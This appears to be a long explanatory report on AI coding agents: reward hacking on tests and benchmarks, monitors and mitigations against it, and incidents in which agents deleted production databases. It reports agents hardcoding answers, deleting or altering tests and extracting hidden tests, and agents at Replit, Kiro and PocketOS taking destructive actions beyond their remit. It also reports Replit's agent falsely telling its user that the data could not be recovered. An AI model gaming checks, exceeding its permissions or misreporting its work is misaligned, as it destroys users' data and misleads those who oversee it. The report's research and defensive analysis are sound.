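The baker would discover this fault only when she needed 100 kilos and bought one sack too many. A programmer who knows that a sack holds 25 kilos would probably not write either function, but a system searching for code that passes the tests may find one of them first. Researchers call a repair overfitted when it passes the tests used to produce it but fails on other inputs.

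### Repairs that deleted the feature

Automated repair had this problem long before language models could write programs. GenProg, a system from around 2010, makes many altered copies of a faulty program, scores each by the number of tests it passes, and produces further copies from the best ones. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

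*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examines the earlier patches, along with those from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. It first checks whether each patched program gave the right output on the tests used to produce its patch, and then whether the patch was correct.

| System | Bugs reportedly fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes the tests | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing patches that only delete something |
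|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, no patch passed even the given tests. The original experiments had missed this because some test scripts checked only that the program ended without signalling an error, and ignored its output. GenProg had correctly fixed two of the remaining 18 bugs. (The last column counts patches instead of bugs, and one bug could have several patches.) The set of 105 was also less suitable than it looked, since 36 of the "bugs" were deliberate changes by developers to their programs' features.

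Deleting code is often an easy way to pass a test. If a program crashes when it prints an invoice with a discount, removing the discount calculation stops the crash, and the patch passes unless some test checks the discount. Some of the deletions Qi and colleagues examined removed safety checks, which opened security holes. To show how little the elaborate search had contributed, the researchers built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It produced passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other systems.

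Better tests kept GenProg from accepting wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones. When Qi and colleagues reran it with corrected scripts and additional tests that exposed its wrong patches, it produced no patches at all for those bugs. Members of the team were developing rival repair systems, so they had an interest in the result. However, they published a test exposing each patch they called incorrect, so others can check their verdicts.

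### Hardcoding by current coding agents

In another early experiment, GenProg had to repair a program that sorted a list. It made the program return an empty list, because the test checked only that the output was in order. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) describe this case in *EvilGenie* as perhaps the first recorded instance of reward hacking in programming, and then test whether modern coding agents do similar things when given the chance.

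The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. For each problem, an agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases with their answers, and the script that ran the tests. The agent could open and edit all of these. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also checked whether the agent had altered the test files, and had other language models read its solution for signs of cheating. A person then reviewed every case that any of these methods flagged.

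The tests for nine of the problems rejected some valid answers or contained a mistake. The table shows the results for the other 145.

| Outcome | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest attempt, but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hardcoded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
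| Partial method that suits the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Outright cheating was rare on these problems. Claude Code's 20.7% consists of what the researchers call heuristic solutions, such as solving small inputs correctly and returning 0 for every large one because 0 is usually right. A user might accept such a solution as a best effort if the agent explained what it had done. Gemini deleted test files only after its solution had passed, probably because it was trained to clean up after itself.

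On the nine problems with defective tests, Codex hardcoded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini in two. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but hardcoding was much more common on these than on the other 145. On some of the nine, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing.

Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Ten of these were hardcoded or heuristic, and the other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual input. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions also passed the hidden tests, because a wrong method can still give the right answer for some inputs. Language models were better than the hidden tests at spotting the cheating. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one genuine solution and missed no known case. But there were only 12 confirmed cases in all,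 nobody read every solution that the models had cleared, and contest problems are much shorter than most real software.

Gabor and colleagues also ran newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a simpler harness. They found no significant trend in cheating over time across all developers, though Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less with each generation. They caution that a better model has less need to cheat on these problems because it solves more of them honestly, but it might still cheat on harder ones.

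### Other judges of code, and how they fail

A developer training a coding model has to score its output, and can use a judge other than tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team that develops Alibaba's language models, compares four kinds of judge the team has used in training.

| Judge | What it examines | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the finished code passes | They miss untested behaviour, and the agent may find the answer elsewhere |
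| Language model with a checklist | Screenshots and source code of a web page | It cannot see how the page behaves in use, and longer code can raise the score |
| Users | Their own experience, shown in their replies | They seldom say when something is right, and some complaints are unfair |
| Autonomous agent | A whole project, compared with its specification | Its verdict is approximate, because the specification leaves most details open |

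The tests came from real projects whose developers had already published the fixes. The Qwen team had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access where a task did not need it. Agents still found published fixes or other traces of the solution in 4.32% of training attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so training would have rewarded finding the solution this way.

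The team therefore added a monitor that checks the log of each attempt for signs such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and lowers the reward when it finds them. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks drawn from real projects, the model trained without the monitor passed 77.8% of tasks. The monitor flagged more than half of those passes, leaving clean, unflagged passes on 36.5% of tasks. The model trained with the monitor passed 65.7% of tasks, with clean passes on 65.0%. Anyone looking only at the test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Across three sets of tasks, flagged passes fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on average, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

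These figures depend on the monitor's count, which would miss any trick not on its list. To reduce this risk, the team had another agent look for new tricks during training and added any it found to the list.

A model that judged web pages against a checklist of about 26 items ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. When the team used this kind of judge as a reward signal, the trained model wrote longer and longer code, which raised its score. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser did not have this problem, because extra code that changes nothing on the page does not raise the score.

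*The Verification Horizon* considers users the most faithful judges, since they know what they wanted. It took their verdicts from senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant. After the opening request, only 3.5% of replies were positive and 20.0% were negative, while the rest simply moved on. Satisfied users rarely say so, and they can be satisfied with the wrong thing, as the approval of GPT-4o's flattery showed. An engineer may also not notice a fault until long after the conversation ends. The paper concludes that no fixed judge will stay reliable as models improve, and that developers have to keep rebuilding the judge.

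### Letting the agent report a bad test

If agents cheat most often when the tests are defective, giving them an alternative to cheating might help. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave agents a tool for reporting problems with the tests, a written policy that banned hardcoding and changes to test files, or both. She used nine EvilGenie problems with defective tests and eight recent models from five developers. Each model tried each problem five times, for 360 attempts per condition.

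| What the agent received | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating. The remaining 19 cases all came from two Gemini models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. The agents kept solving problems instead of only filing reports. They solved 50.6% of the problems with neither measure and 52.5% with both, according to checks that did not rely on the defective tests. The reports were also useful because they identified defects that someone could repair.

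The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Gomez excluded six other models that cheated in less than 8% of attempts, so 23.6% is not a typical rate. She counted any change to a test file as cheating, even when the agent's solution was right and the test was wrong. She also used only nine problems, which she acknowledges is very few. All nine had a defect to report, so the experiment does not show whether the tool helps when an agent hardcodes answers because the problem is too hard for it.

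Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried to suppress the behaviour inside the model. They used records of Qwen3.5-27B at work on tasks with deliberately wrong tests. They marked the passages in which the model decided to cheat and those in which it decided against it, and from the difference in average activations they calculated a direction v that corresponds to cheating. Instead of steering every token by the same amount, they capped the activations, using the rule

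h ← h − max(0, p − τ) · v

Here h stands for the activations, p is their strength in the direction v, and τ is a threshold. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 3. Activations of (2, 1) have a strength of 2, so the rule doesn't change them. Activations of (5, 5) have a strength of 7, so the rule subtracts 4 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (2.6, 1.8) and lowers the strength to the threshold. Most of the model's reasoning stays below the threshold, so the rule doesn't affect it.

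Meek and colleagues report that their methods significantly reduced reward hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and that directions found in coding tasks also worked in other kinds of task. However, they studied only one model, and found that written principles against reward hacking worked well too. They expect such instructions to become less effective in very long sessions, where capping might still work. Capping requires access to a model's activations, which most customers of a closed model don't have.

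### Tests that reject correct code

Defective tests also distort the published scores that people use to choose a coding model. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its change must then pass two kinds of test that it has not seen. Some fail on the old code and pass after the fix. The others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change has not broken anything else.

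OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common defect, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One description mentioned only one fault in a mathematical function, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests checked all of them.

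The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with. But even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 defective ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%.

Models can also pass these tests by recalling a fix instead of working it out, because the projects are public and their fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of some of the original fixes, and sometimes the whole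 fix.

OpenAI therefore recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, confirmed by a researcher, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they let incomplete solutions pass. Lax tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the automated review.

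OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so the company benefits from the finding that some correct solutions were marked as failures. But it published examples that anyone can check, and lax tests inflate its own models' scores too. A score on such a benchmark can include memorised fixes and incomplete solutions as successes, and count correct solutions as failures. It can still separate a strong model from a weak one, but a difference of a few points may mean very little.

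### One model, three scores

Cheating can make a score nearly meaningless. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can handle. A 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

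In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
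|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 3 out of 6 if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 7 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. None of these is clearly the right measure of ability. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those tasks out removes some of the hardest ones, and it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

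METR does not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. From other test results and the general trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

### Would the maintainers accept it?

Code for a real project also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into it. METR (2026) compared maintainers' decisions with test results. It paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

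METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes written by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so some rejections reflect taste or changed standards. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

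Maintainers rejected some correct changes because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other rejected changes broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, even though they had passed the tests. The agents had only one try, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after comments. METR thinks that better prompts or feedback could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later models may do better. The comparison is still good evidence that a test score of 60% does not necessarily mean 60% of an agent's work will be usable.

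### Code that breaks later

Code can pass its tests, satisfy a reviewer and still make the next change harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, tests this over longer periods. It uses 100 stretches of history from 68 real projects, each covering an average of 233 days and 71 successive changes by the project's developers. An agent starts with the old version of the code and has up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests of the new version. In each round, one copy of the model studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another copy changes the code to meet them. Each round starts from the code the previous round produced, so the agent has to work with any mess it has made.

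After each round, the researchers work out how much of the distance the agent has covered. If the old code passes 100 tests, the new version passes 150 and the agent's code passes 130, its progress is 30 out of 50, or 0.6. If it falls below the 100 tests that passed at the start, its progress is negative. The overall score is a weighted average of the progress a after each round i:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

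When γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in three rounds, and another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the declining agent gets 0.46 and the improving one gets 0.63.

The researchers tested 20 models from eight developers. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same developer, and those released in 2026 made the largest gains. But most models finished fewer than 25% of the tasks without a regression, which is when a later change causes a previously passing test to fail. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, finished more than 50% without one.

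This is a demanding standard, because an agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each of 20 rounds would get through a whole task without a regression only about 23% of the time (0.93²⁰). An agent can therefore be fairly reliable in each round and still break something in most long projects. Human developers also break tests as they work, so the result does not show that agents are worse than people at maintenance.

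A late regression also doesn't prove that the agent's earlier code was at fault. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but Chen and colleagues suspect this was because the agents had dealt with the easy requirements first. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) has a method for separating these explanations. It runs each later task twice, once on code with the human developers' earlier changes and once on code with the agent's, so any difference in the results comes from the earlier changes.

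In SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues compared the models' code with the human developers' code on the tasks that the models solved. For 15 of the 20 models, the AI code scored better on Pylint, which checks conventions such as line length and naming. But for all 20, it scored worse on a maintainability index that takes into account how complicated the logic is. A reviewer who judges code by how tidy it looks could easily overrate it.

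## Coding agents that damage live systems

Code that is hard to maintain causes trouble slowly, and a reviewer may still catch it, but the commands a coding agent runs take effect at once. Software teams try to contain mistakes by keeping production, the live system that customers use, separate from development and staging, which are copies where programmers try out changes. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, an agent that was supposed to be working on a copy, or clearing away duplicates, damaged production instead.

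### How one misread result can destroy files

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses the whole conversation to write the next command. If the model treats a failed command as successful, every later command may depend on something that never happened.

This seems to be what went wrong in July 2025 for Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, he reported that the agent misinterpreted a failed attempt to create a folder and permanently deleted his files. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* notes that the GitHub post in which he described this is no longer online.

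An invented example shows how a missing folder can lead to lost files. A baker asks an agent to move three files into a new folder called "archive". The command to create the folder fails, but the agent carries on as if it had worked. Many move commands put a file inside "archive" if that folder exists, but rename the file "archive" if nothing with that name exists.

| Command | What the agent expects | What happens |
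|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "archive" | An empty folder | The command fails |
| Move the invoices to "archive" | The folder holds the invoices | The invoice file is now called "archive" |
| Move the orders to "archive" | The folder holds two files | The order file replaces the invoices |
| Move the recipes to "archive" | The folder holds three files | The recipe file replaces the orders |

The baker has one file left out of three. The moves may produce no error message, because renaming is a normal use of the command. The agent would therefore probably report that it had finished. It could have saved the files by listing the folder's contents before moving anything into it, or by using the option that stops a move from overwriting an existing file.

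An agent can also act on false information about the system. Fortune (2026) reports that developer Alexey Grigorev made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left his automation unable to tell real resources from ones that were safe to delete. The automation erased his production system instead of only removing duplicates. Grigorev recovered his data with help from support staff at AWS, Amazon's cloud division. He later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

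### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language, a way of working known as vibe coding. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app this way for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and about 1,200 company profiles.

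Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). Most of the other details come from Lemkin. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, and according to SaaStr, the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. Masad did not dispute this and wrote that Replit had heard the complaints about the freeze.

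The reason for the deletion is less certain. When questioned, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after its queries returned nothing, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is only a hypothesis. The empty results may still have contributed to the deletion. They can mean that a table contains no data or that the query was wrong, and an agent that assumes the table is empty has no reason to protect it.

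The agent could delete the data because it had permission to write to the app's only database. Lemkin's team had not realised that the version they were building and the live version shared it. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, with no technical barrier to enforce it. The agent could still run every command it could run before, so the freeze worked only as long as the model followed the instruction. SaaStr complains that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce.

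Lemkin recovered the database with Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier state of a project. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback could not help, but he tried it anyway. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes.

SaaStr says the agent lied and tried to conceal what it had done, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A model that lacks the facts about a feature often answers confidently anyway, so ignorance would explain the false statement just as well as deceit. In either case, someone who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known then what he had since learned.

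Masad offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones and building a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Replit now gives each published app its own production database. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can restore a development database to a saved checkpoint and a production database to an earlier moment, with seven days of history on the Core plan. Separating the databases is the more important change because it protects live data even if the agent fails to follow an instruction.

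### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an AWS outage in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The Decoder summarises the report in *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

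Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

Despite their dispute, Amazon and the Financial Times agree that an interruption in December affected a tool for managing costs and that an AI tool was involved, though Amazon called the AI tool's involvement a coincidence. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper attributes the 13-hour duration and the decision to delete the environment to anonymous sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither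 confirmed nor denied the deletion.

Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second outage, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute may partly be about what counts as an AWS outage.

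Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's could both be true. The engineer's permissions explain why it was possible to delete the environment, but not why anyone or anything chose to. The anonymous sources attribute that choice to Kiro. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done equal damage. But unlike a fixed script, which deletes only what its writer told it to, an agent can choose deletion as a way to complete some other task.

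According to the Financial Times, AWS gave the agent the same permissions as the engineer, treating it as an extension of them, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS would normally require a second person's approval. The company later made peer review mandatory for access to production. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, so the engineer presumably either turned this off or approved the action. Amazon's public statement does not make clear which of these happened or how engineers restored the service. If Kiro did delete the environment, they would have had to rebuild it, which could account for the length of the outage.

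### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database on a storage volume.

The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It needed an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent sent one request to Railway, which carried it out without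 asking for confirmation.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion. The two accounts differ on other points.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had fewer powers? | No, every Railway token has full authority | Yes, tokens can cover one workspace or project, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
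| Were there usable backups? | No, they were on the same volume and went with it | Yes, Railway keeps further copies elsewhere, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable |
| What did PocketOS recover? | A copy three months old | All its data |

The last difference mostly comes from timing. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and Abdelwahab wrote after the recovery. Both had an interest in how the story was told. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was promoting its service to people who use agents. Crane seems to be wrong that narrower tokens did not exist, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more power than the work required.

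In the meantime, the old backup left the rental firms with no record of bookings for customers who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The company's payment processor, Stripe, was still charging some newer PocketOS customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

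Crane presents the agent's reply to his questions as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is plausible, but as with Replit, the reply is not independent evidence of what led to the command. The agent also quoted a rule in its instructions against destructive commands, which Crane takes as proof that it broke an explicit safety rule. But that rule was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, and did not mention deleting storage through an API. A model may not see, as a person would, that the same caution applies, and a longer list of forbidden commands would still leave some out.

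Until that week, a Railway user who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API was immediate and final. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions could now be undone for 48 hours too. Abdelwahab's statement that the problem can no longer happen is true of this command, but an agent with access to a database can also delete the records inside it without deleting the volume.

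### Finding the step that went wrong

In the PocketOS case, the command that did the damage was easy to find, but it is harder to decide where the run went wrong. The agent could have saved the data by asking about the credentials, checking which environment the volume belonged to, or leaving the token alone.

In longer runs, the mistake that causes a failure may come many steps before anyone notices the failure. Suppose the baker's agent is tidying up her order system. At step 6 it searches for programs that use a table called "standing_orders", but it searches the wrong folder and finds none. At step 40 it deletes the table as unused. At step 75 it runs the tests, which pass because none of them involves standing orders. On Monday the flour does not arrive. An engineer who looks at the last few steps will see only passing tests. Even if she finds the deletion, it will look reasonable given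 what the agent had found, so she has to trace the fault back to the search at step 6, which returned no error.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. The researchers collected records of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Models then read the records and tried to identify both. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the tasks were not accidents in production. The gap still matters for repair, because an engineer who knows only which agent failed does not know what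 to change.

The definition of a decisive step also shows why people can find it hard to agree on one. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the baker's agent had searched the right folder. An engineer could restore the system to its state at step 6, correct the search and let the agent continue. But because the output varies from run to run, she would have to repeat this many times, with and without the correction. On a live system, she may not be able to restore the earlier state.

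Investigators sometimes have to work out an agent's reasons as well as its mistakes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside investigators had to reconstruct why.

### When agents keep changing the system

Failures are also harder to explain when agents keep changing the software. In *OOM-RL II*, Liu and Chen (2026) examine a year of records from a live share-trading system. Language-model agents made most of the changes to its code, while a human operator set their tasks and supervised deployment. The trading account did badly for part of the spring and then rebounded strongly.

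Liu and Chen could not confirm the easy explanation that the market turned against the model for a while and then recovered. The code and settings had changed during the bad period, and the records did not fully show which version had produced each recommendation, so they could not establish that a single, unchanged model had lost money and then recovered, or that any one fault had caused the losses.

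They separate four kinds of claim, each of which needs more evidence than the one before. The first is that an outcome occurred, such as a loss. The second is that the result was poor compared with a stated reference, such as a market index over the same weeks. The third links the problem to one part of the system, and the fourth names its cause. An account statement can establish the first kind of claim but not the fourth.

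Liu and Chen also give a test for whether the records settle a claim. Let H be the set of all histories of the system that fit the records and some stated assumptions. The records settle a claim C only if at least one such history exists and

C(h₁) = C(h₂) for every pair of histories h₁ and h₂ in H

which means that the claim has the same answer in every history that could have happened.

Suppose an agent rewrites a baker's ordering program on Tuesday, and on the same day the program orders 200 kilos of flour instead of 20. The records include both the rewrite and the order but not their times, so an investigator can't tell whether the old or new code placed the order, or whether the rewrite caused the mistake. If the program had stored its version number with each order, the investigator could tell which code placed it.

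Even then, the baker would not know whether the old code would have ordered 20 kilos. She could find out by running it on Tuesday's inputs, if she had kept them. A trading firm can rerun its code too, but it can't rerun the market to see how later decisions would have turned out. Liu and Chen therefore stress that complete records identify which version acted but do not by themselves prove what caused the loss.

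The trading system also used a language model to propose diagnoses. In June 2026 the model suggested changing a date setting that had no effect in the mode the system was using. According to the configuration notes, nobody applied the change. A model's plausible diagnosis can fail this way even when the system is documented fairly carefully.

The study covers one system, chosen for analysis after the events, and its proposed record-keeping method has not been tested in use. The study acknowledges that the problem is not unique to agents, because human programmers change live systems too. Agents make it more pressing because they change code faster and more often.

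### What limits the damage

Instructions and later diagnosis are both unreliable, so the most dependable protection is to restrict what an agent can do. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had only allowed changes to web addresses, Railway would have refused the deletion, however mistaken the agent was. Railway lets users restrict a token to one project or environment, but this is weaker protection. If the web addresses belonged to production, a token limited to production could have changed them and could still have deleted the production volume. Crane's demand that tokens also be limited by type of operation is therefore reasonable. Agents should also be unable to read credentials they do not need. Railway's newer connection for AI tools stores no tokens on the user's disk, issues only short-lived ones, and lets the user choose which projects they cover.

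When a task requires deletion, a person can approve each irreversible action. Software outside the model has to enforce this approval, because Replit's agent went ahead without it despite being told not to. Crane suggests a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. If an agent also asks about every harmless command, people will probably stop reading the requests, so it is better to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Railway's website similarly groups changes and applies them only after the user has had a chance to review them together.

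A person can also approve a harmful command because it looks correct. In mid-2026 a user of Cursor on Windows reported that a delete command had removed far more than intended. A reply in the thread, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, explains that when one command-line program passes such a command to another, certain quotation marks can reduce the folder's path to the root of the drive. The command also bypasses the Recycle Bin. Someone who checked the path before approving the command might have seen nothing wrong. Running the agent in a container, an isolated environment with access to only a few folders, would have limited the loss even if someone had approved the command.

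Backups help when the other measures fail, as long as they are recent and the agent's credentials cannot delete them. A business that backs up its database every night can lose at most about a day's records, whereas the copy that PocketOS first restored was missing three months' worth. A period for undoing deletions helps only if someone notices the loss in time. If an agent deletes a little-used database on Friday afternoon and nobody notices until Monday morning, a 48-hour period has already ended. Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample for him. Teams should also practise restoring their data so that they know before an outage whether rollback works, because the agent may be wrong about it.

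Complete logs let engineers work out which of these protections failed. The log of an agent's run should include what engineers need to reproduce any failure, the credentials the agent used, and the name of anyone who gave approval. Liu and Chen would also link each recommendation to the exact code and data behind it and, separately, to what people then did. Engineers must keep the log where the agent cannot change it, because an agent that can delete a production database can also delete a log file.

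## Reviewing AI-written code and deciding how far to trust it

Narrow permissions and good backups limit what an agent can destroy, but they don't stop a developer from accepting faulty code. Someone has to decide how closely to check each change an agent proposes, and the decision depends on how far they trust the agent.

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability on the task at hand justifies. Suppose an agent gets 95% of small web-page changes right but only 60% of changes to payment code. A developer trusts it too much if she accepts its payment code unread, and too little if she rewrites its web pages by hand. If both kinds of change are equally common, the agent is right about 78% of the time overall, but a developer who applies that average to every change will overestimate its payment code and underestimate its web-page changes.

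Reliance is something people do, and it can differ from what they say about trust. Surveys mostly record what they say.

### What developers say and what they do

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output and 46% distrusted it. Distrust had risen from 31% the year before, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). A year later, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that more than 87% had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31%. (The 2025 results give 33%.)

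Much of this jump may come from a change in the question. In 2025 respondents placed themselves on a scale from high trust to high distrust. In 2026 they chose from these answers:

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
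| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
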